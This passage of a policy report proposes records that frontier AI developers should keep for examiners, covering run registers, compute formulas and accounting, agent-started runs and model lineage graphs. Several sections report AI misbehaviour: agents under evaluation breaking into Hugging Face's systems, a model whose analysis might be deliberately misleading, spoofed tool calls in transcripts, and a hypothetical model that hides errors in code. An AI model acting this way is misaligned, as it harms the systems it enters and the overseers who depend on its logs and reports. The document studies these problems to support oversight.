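The same paper explains how missing evidence limits what auditors can conclude. Structural documents, such as charters and board minutes, show how a company intends to govern itself, and procedural documents show how it designed its controls. Without operational evidence, such as incident records and interviews, auditors can judge a control's design but not whether it works in practice. Without technical evidence, such as logs and evaluation outputs, they may be unable to give any meaningful assurance about the model. California's law mostly produces published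 frameworks and summaries, so an examiner with only those could learn a lot about what a company intends to do but little about what it does.

Brundage and colleagues fill most of the gaps. They list what auditors might need to see, including logs of how a company allocated its compute, comparisons of declared and logged compute, the checkpoint histories of related models, approval emails, escalation threads and decision logs. But the list covers all kinds of access, and much of it could not become a record-keeping duty. For example, auditors might also sit in on meetings, interview executives and chat informally with employees.

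They also estimate what auditors could detect with different amounts of access. At the lowest of their four grades, an audit relies on access to the model and the company's own statements about its training, so it would miss undisclosed training runs and deliberate concealment. At the second grade, auditors also see samples of training logs and records of compute allocation, which should expose carelessness and cherry-picked test results, but they could still miss an undisclosed run. Auditors would expect to detect a large hidden run only from the third grade, which gives them detailed logs and full compute accounting. A drafter who wants examiners to find hidden runs must therefore require compute records for the whole company, not just for the declared runs.

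Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, considers an earlier stage. He lists eight things a company could tell the public or its government before a large run:

- the expected start and end dates
- the expected compute
- a description of the training data
- the expected capabilities and risks
- how staff will monitor the model during training
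- the location, owner, capacity and energy source of the computing cluster
- the security measures
- who will evaluate the model, with what resources and for how long.

A government could check several of these items against each other. Scaling laws, which are observed patterns in how models improve with more compute and data, imply that the length of the run, the compute, the amount of data and the expected capability should be roughly in proportion. If a company forecast a modest model but planned to train it with an enormous amount of compute, the government would have reason to ask why. After training, it could also check whether the evaluators got as many weeks as they were promised.

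Belfield's list includes forecasts and plans, which the two audit papers mostly leave out. These pass the three tests easily. A licensing authority would want to check an honest forecast, and staff can't write one once they know how a model turned out. By contrast, the energy source helps governments estimate emissions but would not change a safety decision, and Belfield notes that outsiders can often identify it from satellite data.

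He argues that the burden would be small because companies already hold all this information before they start a run. That is plausible, since nobody commits so much money to a run without a plan. But staff may later overwrite the plan, so the law would still have to require companies to keep the original.

### Testing the list on the July 2026 investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The outside investigation that followed is probably the best available test of what examiners need, because experienced investigators had a cooperative company and still had trouble with the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes the work in detail.

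Two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had agreed seven questions with the company, including which models were involved, what instructions the agents had received and the order of the main events. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed.

The investigation did not set out to cover several matters a supervisor would care about: how well the safeguards worked, how far the intrusion went, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. It mainly addressed the last of the eight questions in the first table, about what the model did. It is therefore a good test of activity logs but provides almost no evidence about approvals or safeguard changes.

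The main evidence was a set of transcripts, each a log of one agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI first supplied about 80 and then about 200 more, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much these roughly 285 transcripts covered, the investigators used a copy of messages that the agents had sent. They took a random sample, picked out the 15 messages related to the intrusion, and looked for the transcript each came from, but found only three. A sample that small is consistent with anywhere from about 4% to 48% of such messages having a transcript in the set. OpenAI repeated the exercise with around 300 messages and put the share at roughly 30%, which meant the investigators had spent two visits on a set that left out most of the relevant activity.

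For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simpler and broader search, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators sampled 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact action that had sent them. They linked six more to agents in the set without finding the action. METR concluded that the set included nearly all the relevant agents but only a bit over 90% of their activity, because many transcripts had parts missing.

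The investigators could measure these gaps only because two separate systems had recorded the same events. With the transcripts alone, they would have had to take OpenAI's word for how complete the set was. That is a good reason to require at least one independent record of what agents do, even if it is much less detailed than the main log.

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct these within the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated them by finding places where a computer's reply happened to include the time and filling in the steps between. When they hid known times and tried to predict them, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, and 99.8% were within five minutes. But the method was unreliable where known times were sparse, and the worst error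 in the check was about nine hours. The investigators could recover most of the information, but doing so used up scarce days on site. Logging the time of each action in the first place would have been much easier.

The investigators also could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated, encrypted and closed to its own researchers. That may well have been a sensible precaution, but it meant the investigators depended entirely on the logs and could not test their explanations by running the model again. An order to preserve a model after an incident should specify whether an examiner may use it and under what security.

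Reading the material was expensive. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), so the investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents. They used roughly $400,000 worth of AI usage, which OpenAI provided free. That is about $300 per transcript, though some of the usage went on other material. By comparison, Brundage and colleagues guess, with very high uncertainty, that a whole audit at their lowest grade would cost $300,000 to $600,000. The AI agents also made mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data when it drew up a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The agents ran on one of the OpenAI models under investigation, and METR could not rule out that the model's analysis was deliberately misleading.

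A duty to keep activity logs after an incident would have helped with some of this, but only if this incident had triggered it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) points out that the incident did not have to be reported under California's SB 53, which defines reportable incidents narrowly. If a record-keeping law had used the same definition, OpenAI could have deleted the logs without breaking that law. The duty should apply at least whenever a developer's model gains unauthorised access to someone else's systems, and the supervisor should be able to order developers to keep logs in other cases.

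### Whether more records improve oversight

One objection is that supervisors already have more material than they can read, and that extra records would mainly give them false confidence. The July investigation provides evidence for and against this. The investigators substantially revised their report after receiving the larger set of transcripts, so more records clearly helped. But they also ran automated searches whose results they had no time to read.

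Goyal and colleagues tested how much auditors gain from deeper access to a model, more data from it, or more computing power for their own analysis. They did not test logs or documentation, which they mention only as possible extensions. Their experiments are still useful because they measured whether extra evidence improved the auditor's answer.

They used a "probe", a small neural network trained to carry out one audit task, in place of a human auditor. They varied how many of the model's internal layers the probe had access to, how many queries or transcripts it had, and the probe's size. They ran every combination 64 times with different random starting conditions.

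The first task, tested on 1,650 small models trained for the purpose, was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people. With a reasonably large probe, more queries cut the probe's average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while deeper access to the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the difference between groups is a property of the model's outputs, so an auditor can measure it by collecting more outputs.

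In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input, and the probe had to detect the switch. The researchers scored the probe on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe with access to only the model's final prediction stayed at about 0.5, however much data or computing power it had. Access to the model's raw score added 0.08 on average, access to the last internal layer added 0.06, and access to the first added 0.05.

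The third task, scored the same way, was to detect lies told by four large language models. A probe with 3,000 transcripts but no access to the internal layers scored 0.90. With 100 transcripts and access to one internal layer, it scored 0.92, and with 3,000 transcripts and one layer, it scored 0.98. Access to more layers improved the score by almost nothing on average.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were not in their training data. With the most data and the deepest access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. Adding transcripts often lowered the score on unfamiliar lies slightly, by about 0.02 on average when the probe had access to internal layers. Deeper access also lowered the score on one kind of lie. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had learned details specific to the lies they were trained on.

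The examiners in these experiments were small neural networks, and a human examiner reading approval records would probably go wrong in different ways, so the experiments cannot show which records a law should require. They do support starting from the supervisor's question, because the most valuable resource depended on the task. Data and computing power mattered most for comparing the two groups, while access to the model mattered most for detecting switched answers and lies. The results also weigh against fixing a detailed list in a statute. With only the text of the replies, the lie detector scored 0.78 on one language model and 0.91 on another, so a rule based on one model might be badly wrong for the next. A legislature could put the supervisor's questions in the statute and leave the list of records to regulations that officials can update.

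The objection is also stronger against reading every record than against keeping every record, because an examiner can ignore an irrelevant log but has no way to consult one the company has deleted. Storage does have drawbacks, including the risk of theft, and staff may write less frankly if they expect an examiner to read their messages. These are reasons to keep the bulkiest and most sensitive material only when something triggers the duty to keep it.

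The order in which an examiner reads the records matters more than how many there are. She can start with the short ones, such as approvals, hashes and lists of safeguard changes, and use them to decide which long logs to open. If the list of safeguard changes shows that someone switched off a filter on 3 May, and the first complaint arrived on 6 May, she can ask for three days of logs instead of a year's.

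## Recording training runs and the computing power they use

A run register is a developer's list of every training run above a minimum size. Each entry records the plan for the run, the weights it started from, the compute it used and how it ended. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposed a government database in which developers would register frontier models before deployment and report the compute used for training, retraining and post-training. That database would leave out models that were never deployed, but a run register includes them because staff open each entry before anyone knows how the run will turn out.

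The table below lists the entries, with an invented run as an example. Engineers usually start runs through a scheduler, the program that assigns chips to jobs, which can fill in several entries automatically.

| Entry | What to record | When | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A name that staff never reuse, also attached to the job in the scheduler | Before the start | R-0412 |
| Purpose | What the run is for, with a link to the forecast of the model's capabilities | Before the start | Pretraining a new general-purpose model |
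| Starting weights | Hash of the checkpoint, or "none" for a new model | Before the start | None |
| Data version | Hash of the dataset, a description, and the planned number of tokens | Before the start | D-88, 3 × 10¹³ tokens |
| Code and configuration | Exact version of the training code and settings | Before the start | Version 7f3a |
| Hardware and site | Type and number of chips, number format, data centre and its owner | Before the start | 30,000 chips, 16-bit, rented site |
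| Planned compute | Best estimate, lowest and highest plausible figures, method and inputs | Before the start | 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Approver | Name, date, conditions and any objections | Before the start | Head of training, 3 March |
| Start | Time from the scheduler | At the start | 9 March |
| Stops, restarts and changes | Time, reason and who decided | During the run | Six-hour stop on 2 April for a network repair |
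| Actual compute | Total for the run, and running total for the model | At the end of the run | 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Outcome | Completed, paused or abandoned, with the reason and the hash of the last checkpoint | At the end of the run | Completed 18 May |

The minimum size should be well below any legal threshold. A cut-off of 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the usual American threshold, would exempt most experiments, since a run of that size takes about 700,000 chip-hours on the chips in the example. For smaller jobs, the scheduler's log is enough. Runs that continue from the weights of earlier runs should count together with them, because a company could otherwise split a large run into pieces that each fall below the cut-off.

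The data entry needs a description as well as a hash, because an examiner cannot learn from a hash what the dataset contains. Belfield suggests describing, for instance, how much biological sequence data the dataset includes and what the company did to prevent data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in the training data.

Separate entries for every stop and restart could easily make the register too long to use. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts the rate of hardware failures in a cluster of 100,000 chips at about one every 30 minutes. It recommends that regulators accept aggregate figures, such as the average number of chips in use, instead of a log for every chip. Automatic restarts after a failure can therefore be recorded as a daily count, but a decision to stop the run,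 return to an earlier checkpoint, or change the data or settings should have its own dated entry with a reason.

Abandoned runs need a closing entry as much as successful ones do. The entry should give the reason for stopping, because a supervisor would react very differently to a lack of money, a disappointing model, and a model that had begun to behave deceptively in tests. It should also state whether staff deleted the weights, since someone could resume the run a year later if the weights still exist.

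### Which entries must exist before the run starts

Staff must fill in the table down to the approver before the run starts. If they did so afterwards, they could adjust the purpose to fit the result and the plan to fit the compute they used.

Companies will have this information before a large run begins. According to Erben and colleagues, a developer has finalised the configuration and committed the computing resources between a few days and two weeks beforehand, and can by then give minimum and maximum durations for the run. They base this on limited public information and informal conversations with company staff, but Belfield also argues that companies have such information before a run starts.

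The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) already assume this kind of planning. The guidelines do not bind providers, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Providers should estimate the total training compute before the large pretraining run starts. If the estimate meets the EU's threshold, they must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining their method. If the estimate is below the threshold, they should monitor actual and expected compute throughout the model's life, in case later training pushes the total over it. A large company probably could not do that reliably without something like a run register.

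To help ensure that each entry is completed before the job starts, the company can configure its scheduler to block any job above the minimum size that lacks a complete entry. This would prevent accidental omissions, although an engineer with administrator rights could bypass it.

When a plan changes, staff should add the new figure on a dated line and leave the original in place. After several runs, an examiner can compare the planned compute with the compute actually used. If staff estimate honestly, some figures should turn out too high and others too low. If a company's runs regularly exceed their planned compute, and the plans are often just below a legal threshold, the examiner has good reason to look at how staff made the estimates.

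### Two ways to calculate training compute

The first method works from the model's design:

C = 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP. N is the number of active parameters, the weights the model uses to process each token, and D is the number of tokens it processes in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter per token. Running the model forwards on a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards to calculate how to adjust each weight takes about four more.

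The invented run has 4 × 10¹¹ active parameters and 3 × 10¹³ tokens, so

C = 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The word "active" matters because many large models use only some of their weights for each token. If this model had 2 × 10¹² weights in total, someone who used that number for N would overstate the compute fivefold. The formula also leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the texts, but this usually makes little difference. Erben and colleagues found that the formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a more detailed calculation.

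The second method works from the hardware:

C = K × H × L × U

K is the number of chips, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, L is the length of the run in seconds, and U is utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips achieved. For 30,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, running for 70 days (about 6.05 × 10⁶ seconds) at 40% utilisation,

C = 30,000 × 10¹⁵ × (6.05 × 10⁶) × 0.4 ≈ 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

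A reporting form should name each quantity in words, because the letters used as symbols vary between sources. The European Commission, for example, uses N for the number of chips and P for the number of parameters.

Two of the hardware inputs are easy to get wrong. Peak speed depends on the number format, since a chip typically performs twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Utilisation is ambiguous because monitoring tools often report the share of time a chip was busy, which can be close to 100% while the chip does less than half the arithmetic it could. The correct input to the formula is the share of peak arithmetic, which is typically between 20% and 60% for language models.

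Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both estimates so that a regulator can compare them. The two methods usually agree to within a factor of two. But the comparison can be circular, because engineers often calculate utilisation by multiplying the number of tokens processed per second by 6N and dividing by the chips' peak speed. If the developer then puts that utilisation into the hardware formula, the result will match the estimate based on the token count, even if that count is false.

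The examiner can still use the comparison to judge whether the utilisation is plausible. In the example, 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is 39.7% of what the chips could have done in 70 days, which is unremarkable. If the company reported only half the tokens, the implied utilisation would be just under 20%, at the bottom of the normal range. The examiner would want an explanation, but the company might have a good one. If it reported a fifth of the tokens, the implied utilisation would be 8%, and few companies would run an expensive cluster so inefficiently for ten weeks. The check therefore catches large understatements but probably misses moderate ones, so the register should include utilisation measured independently of the token count, if the hardware allows it.

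The same study would treat a gap of more than tenfold between the two estimates as evidence of non-compliance. That seems much too lenient when the methods normally agree within a factor of two. The study also proposes using the harmonic mean of the two estimates, which is closer to the smaller number. For estimates of 7 × 10²⁵ and 1.4 × 10²⁶, the ordinary average is 1.05 × 10²⁶, but the harmonic mean is about 9.3 × 10²⁵, which falls below the American threshold. A drafter could avoid this by requiring developers to use the higher estimate unless they can explain the difference.

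### How later training can cross a threshold

At 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the invented model is below 10²⁶ when pretraining ends. Now suppose the company spends another 3.5 × 10²⁵ on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. On the same chips, at a lower utilisation of 25%, that would take about 54 days. The total is then

7.2 × 10²⁵ + 3.5 × 10²⁵ = 1.07 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

California's threshold counts the compute used in pretraining together with that used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), so the model is now above it. The model crossed the threshold about four-fifths of the way through the later training, which a register of pretraining runs alone would not show. The register should therefore include a running total for each model, which staff calculate by adding each new run's compute to the total for the weights it started from.

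The 6ND formula undercounts the computing used in reinforcement learning, because it covers only the tokens that the company trains on. The model first generates many answers for a scoring system to grade, and this takes computing even for answers that the company throws away. The hardware method counts all of this, as long as the work happens on chips the company can monitor.

The European Commission lets providers use any estimation method if, in their best judgement, the estimate is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. They must document their assumptions and the uncertainty. This tolerance is sensible for an estimate made before training, but near a threshold such as 10²⁶, the estimate may not show whether a developer has crossed it. If the reported total is 1.07 × 10²⁶, the true figure could be anywhere from about 7.5 × 10²⁵ to 1.4 × 10²⁶. A law should say that the developer's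 best estimate decides whether the threshold applies, or some developers will claim the bottom of the range. It could also require full workings for any estimate above about 7.7 × 10²⁵, the lowest figure from which a 30% error could reach 10²⁶.

### The dispute over which computing counts

According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pretraining accounted for 90–99% of a model's training compute when EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act, so disagreements about the rest hardly mattered. Developers now rely much more on reasoning training, data that other models generate, and distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". Epoch AI points out that regulatory frameworks often leave out the compute used for these methods.

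The 2024 *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sets out how leading developers would like to count the computing operations used in training. They would leave out recomputation, in which chips repeat some calculations during training because storing the results would take too much memory. They would also leave out discarded versions and branches, because information from these does not explicitly enter the final model. All operations counted would have equal weight, whatever the number format, and developers could use approximations that change the total by less than 5%. If several variants of one model crossed a threshold, the company would report only the best of them every six months.

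The exclusions all reduce what the Forum's own members would have to report, so they deserve a sceptical reading. The exclusion for recomputation holds up well. Without it, if two companies trained identical models, the one whose chips had less memory would report a higher total. The exclusion for discarded branches is harder to judge. Engineers learn from failed branches, and those lessons improve the final model, but it would be nearly impossible to work out how much of a failed experiment's compute belongs to which later model. Erben and colleagues would also exclude such experiments, comparing them to earlier published research, which improves new models but isn't counted in their compute.

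The European Commission starts from a broader rule that providers should account for all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and then lists exceptions. The table compares its position with the Forum's.

| Activity | Frontier Model Forum, 2024 | European Commission, 2025 | What to put in the register either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | Leave out | Leave out | Whether the run used it, and roughly how much |
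| Discarded branches and failed experiments | Leave out discarded branches | Leave out, if only people learned from them | A separate entry with the outcome "abandoned" |
| Generating synthetic data | No rule | Count, unless the data is public | Tokens generated and tokens kept |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | No rule | Leave out | The teacher's identifier |
| Training a reward model that scores answers | No rule | Leave out | A separate entry |
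| Combining separately trained models | Count all, if the company then trains them together | Count all | The identifier of each model |

Synthetic data is the most contested item. The European Commission counts the computing used to generate it, including for samples that the developer rejected. Erben and colleagues would count none of this computing where the data could be reused for other models. They argue that such data resembles a dataset written by people, and that auditors can't easily tell which model produced a given text. But they concede that the AI Act's recitals list synthetic data generation among the activities whose computing counts.

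The choice can decide whether a law applies. Suppose a model with 4 × 10¹¹ active parameters generates 10¹³ tokens, and the company keeps a tenth of them. Generating text needs only the forward pass, which takes about two operations per parameter per token, so the job takes 2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the new model's other training takes 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the total is 1.03 × 10²⁶, which is above the threshold. Counting only the tokens the company kept would give 9.6 × 10²⁵, which is below it.

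The EU exception excludes the computing power used in a data-generation experiment that fails if the developer discards all the results. But if the developer keeps 10 samples out of 100, the computing power used to generate the other 90 still counts. A company could therefore be tempted to describe a wasteful generation job as several failed experiments and one small success. Recording each job and its purpose before it starts would make this harder to do.

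Distillation creates a bigger gap. A company could train a teacher model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, never release it, and sell a student model whose own training took a small fraction of that. The American laws would still apply, because they cover developers that have trained any model above the threshold. The EU's duties apply to models on its market, so if the student's own total was below the EU threshold, the Commission might have to designate it as a systemic-risk model on other grounds.

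Counts of training compute differ most when a developer combines models. If a developer builds one model from ten existing ones, each trained separately with 10²⁵ FLOP, the European Commission would count the total, 10²⁶. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest figure, 10²⁵, because they argue that the combined model mostly draws on abilities the parts already have. They admit that this could let developers hide computing power.

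Legislators have to settle these questions for the threshold but not for the register. If each activity has its own entry, a supervisor can work out the total under the Forum's rules, the EU's, or some later rule. Separate entries are much easier to produce if developers keep the activities apart from the start. When two jobs share a chip, its usage figures cannot be split between them, which is one reason Erben and colleagues advise lawmakers against excluding any specific techniques.

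### Checking the register against other records

The developer supplies everything in the register. An examiner can test it by comparing the computing power the company had with the uses it declared. Researchers who study how countries could verify AI treaties call this compute accounting. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains that if declared uses account for a high enough share of the total, too little computing power remains for a large undeclared use on the clusters in question.

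In this invented balance, a company with 100,000 chips has 100,000 × 70 × 24 = 168 million chip-hours available over the 70 days of run R-0412.

| Use | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Run R-0412 | 50.4 |
| Other registered runs | 30.0 |
| Serving customers | 60.0 |
| Evaluations and generating data | 10.0 |
| Repairs and idle time | 9.6 |
| Unexplained | 8.0 |
| Total | 168.0 |

The 8 million unexplained chip-hours are less than 5% of the total, but at 40% utilisation they are enough for about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than the EU's threshold for systemic risk. They are too few for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which would need about 69 million chip-hours. The examiner should convert any gap into FLOP before deciding whether it is small.

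She should also check the large categories. If the company actually spent half of the 60 million hours labelled "serving customers" on training, that training could have used more than 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. She could use the volume of customer requests to estimate roughly how many chips the service needed.

Four kinds of evidence help to fill in such a balance:

- **Scheduler logs** list each job with its chips, start and end. They are the most detailed source, but the developer controls them.
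- **Cloud bills** come from another company. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud providers calculate each customer's compute with the hardware formula, check the sum against the chip-hours they billed, and report it to the US government twice a year. For R-0412, the bill should show about 50.4 million chip-hours.
- **Chip inventories** set the upper limit. Purchase records, rental contracts and chip sellers' sales figures all help to establish how many chips the company has.
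- **Energy use** is a rough check that works even in the company's own data centres. If each chip, with its share of servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, R-0412 would use about a million kilowatt-hours a day. The meter could not distinguish 6.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP from 7.3 × 10²⁵, but it would show if the cluster ran at full power for 100 days when the register lists 70.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that cloud records cover one provider at a time, that they miss the chips a company owns, and that a customer could split its work between providers. The records are also less independent when the developer and the cloud provider belong to the same company, as at Google. Erben and colleagues find it unclear whether the AI Act gives the supervisor a legal basis for obtaining cloud data, and note that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. They suggest that developers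 could volunteer this data. A stronger approach would be to require developers, as part of the record-keeping duty, to authorise each of their cloud providers to send its totals directly to the supervisor.

Even an honest company's figures will not match exactly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of an operator that declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵ because of recomputation. That allowance is generous, because repeating the entire forward pass once raises the work from about six operations per parameter per token to eight, an increase of a third. An examiner should look for a further cause if the gap is much larger than a third. The next table lists common mismatches.

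| Mismatch | Innocent explanation | Worrying explanation | What would tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips did more operations than 6ND implies | Recomputation, or a return to an earlier checkpoint | The company trained on more tokens than it declared | Training settings, and token counts saved with checkpoints |
| Cloud bill shows more hours than the register | Reserved chips stood idle, or jobs failed to start | An unregistered run | Scheduler logs and energy use |
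| Register shows more hours than the bill | Some of the run used the company's own chips | An undisclosed supplier | Chip inventory and contracts |
| Many jobs just below the minimum size | A planned series of experiments | Someone split a large run | Whether each job started from the last one's weights |
| High energy use after the recorded end | The chips moved to customer service | The run continued | Scheduler logs and checkpoint dates |

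One innocent mismatch should not worry an examiner much. Several that all make the company's total look smaller should.

She can also use scaling laws to compare the model's performance with its reported compute. A model that performs unusually well for its compute may have had more training than the company declared. But it may just have had better data or a good teacher model, so this check is best for choosing which runs to examine first.

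### Recording runs that AI agents start or change

The register must list an approver for every run. This is straightforward when an engineer plans the run and a manager approves it, but less so when an AI agent writes the training code, picks the settings and submits the job. In April 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, with engineers approving it. *Agentic process evidence* points out that once an agent's session ends, there is no colleague left to ask about the change.

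That paper, by two authors at the software company JFrog, proposes a way to attach a record of the agent's work to each code change. It works as follows:

1. Software outside the agent's reach logs each session: the prompts, the agent's reasoning and replies, and the tools it used, each with a time. The log also has an identifier and can name the session that started this one.
2. When someone commits the code, meaning saves it as a new version, the software creates a statement about that version. The statement names an accountable owner and gives the location and hash of each session log.
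3. The software signs the statement cryptographically, so that any later edit is detectable.
4. Before the company puts the code into use, an automatic check looks for a valid statement and blocks the code if there is none.

The paper describes a design and reports no results from using it. JFrog sells tools for managing software releases, so it has a commercial interest in the idea. But most of the design's parts, such as the signing format, already exist, and it would suit a run register well with a few changes.

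The main change needed is to make the statement about the training run. An agent can start a large run with code that nobody has altered for weeks, and a system that makes statements only about new code would produce no record of the launch. The design allows for other kinds of process, such as reviewing code or resolving a support case, so a company could add training runs. Some optional fields should also become mandatory, including the model and the parent session, which an examiner needs to trace a chain of agents back to a person. The log has separate fields for the model requested and the model actually used, and both are useful because developers sometimes change which model a name refers to.

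For a run that an agent starts or changes, the register should therefore include:

- the person whose task the agent was working on
- the agent's session, every parent session, and the hashes of their logs
- the model and version that the agent ran on
- the permission it relied on, who granted it, and its limits
- the person who approved this particular run, if anyone did.

The permission matters because nobody will approve thousands of small experiments one at a time. A manager might reasonably let an agent start any run below 10²² FLOP, but a thousand such runs could add up to almost 10²⁵ FLOP, so the permission also needs a limit on total compute. A human should always approve runs above the register's minimum size.

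A name in the approver field may not show that anyone reviewed the run. If one engineer approved 300 runs in an afternoon, each within a few seconds of the request, she probably did not read them. The register should record the time of the request, the time of the approval, and what was on the approver's screen. With these fields, the company could also calculate the share of its compute that went to autonomous work, which ARI wants developers to report every quarter.

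A signature proves that a particular system produced a statement and that nobody has edited it since, but not that the statement is complete or true. Session logs can also mislead. *Agentic process evidence* reports that an independent review of the July 2026 incident found spoofed tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The register should therefore use the scheduler's records for the basic facts of a launch, such as the time, the number of chips and the account that submitted the job. The agent's log can then help explain why the agent started the run.

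## Recording how models descend from one another and which checkpoints to keep

The run register lists a company's runs one by one. An examiner who starts from a model on sale also needs a lineage graph, so that she can trace the model's weights back to the runs and models behind them, and forward to whatever staff later made from them. Each point in the graph is a saved set of weights, named by the hash of its file. Each arrow is an operation that made new weights from existing ones, such as fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, merging, distillation or compression (storing weights in less space, usually by rounding them).

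*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) defines a "model tree", in which every fine-tuned model has exactly one parent. A developer needs a more general graph for its records, because a merged model has several parents and a distilled model descends from both its initial weights and its teacher.

The table continues the invented example of run R-0412. In practice, a hash would replace each letter.

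| Point | What it is | How staff made it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Large base model | Pretraining from random weights, run R-0412 |
| B | Large finished model | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from A, run R-0431 |
| C | Compressed model, on sale | Rounding B's weights from 16 bits to 8 |
| D | Small base model | Pretraining from random weights, run R-0398 |
| E | Small model, on sale | Training D on answers that B wrote, run R-0440 |

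A leads to B, B leads to C, and B and D both lead to E. An examiner could use this graph to answer three questions.

**Did staff test the model that customers use?** The company ran its safety tests on B but sells C. Their hashes differ, and the only step between them is compression, so she can ask whether anyone repeated the tests on C.

**Which models would an emergency order cover?** Under the default rule in the July text of the FRONTIER Act, an order against B would also cover its compressed version C and probably E, which was trained on B's answers. An order against C, the product that officials have heard of, would cover only C, because it has no descendants. Officials should check the graph before deciding which model to name.

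Suppose testers find that E hides errors in the code it writes. To trace where this habit came from, they can run the same test on B and D. If B has the habit and D does not, E probably learned it from B's answers, and C is likely to have it too.

The run register already supplies most of the training arrows, since each entry gives the starting weights and the final hash. But merging and compression need so little computing that they would fall far below the register's minimum size, so the company must record them separately. The simplest rule is to add a point whenever staff test a set of weights, release it, put it to internal use, or use it to make another model. Each arrow should then include:

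- for training, the run identifier
- for distillation, the teacher's hash, the hash of the collected answers, and their share of the training data
- for merging, the hash of every parent, the proportions and the method
- for compression, the method, the number format and the software version.

Saving the same weights in a different file format also changes the hash. The record needs an arrow from the original file to the converted one, or the two will look like unrelated models to the examiner.

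### Cases that complicate the graph

A company that has only bought answers from another company's model can't compute that model's hash. It can instead record the provider, the product name, the dates, the number of exchanges and the hash of the answers it collected.

Such records would bear on several current disputes over distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude, and in June it made a similar accusation against Alibaba. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes a Chinese expert who replied that distillation is widely used and that the allegations are meant to hold back China's AI. In September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI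 accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026). The accusers can see who queried their models but not what the other company did with the answers. An examiner with the student model's training data could check. However, a company that knowingly broke another's terms has good reason to leave the teacher model out of its records, so the examiner should compare the declared teachers with the training data.

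Companies also borrow parts of models. In January 2026, South Korea's science ministry disqualified Naver Cloud from a national project to build independent AI models. According to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026), the company had used open-source video and audio encoders, which turn images and sound into a form the main model can process. The licences allowed this, but the project required teams to train from newly initialised weights. Ten outside experts reviewed the teams' technical reports and training logs. A graph that shows each model as a single point would not show a borrowed encoder, so components with their own training history need their own points.

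Some models change constantly. If a company updated a model's weights every hour, it would add 8,760 points to the graph each year. Those entries would fit in a small text file, but full copies of every version could take up an enormous amount of space. The company could record the hash of every version and keep full copies only at fixed intervals and whenever staff run safety tests. If the updates change only a small add-on to the weights, it can keep every version of the add-on and one copy of the weights that stay the same.

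One product name may cover several models, with software choosing between them for each request. The company should keep a dated list of the hashes of the models behind each name, and log the hash of the model that produced each answer. Otherwise, an examiner can't trace a customer's complaint about "the assistant" to a particular model.

### Testing from outside whether one model derives from another

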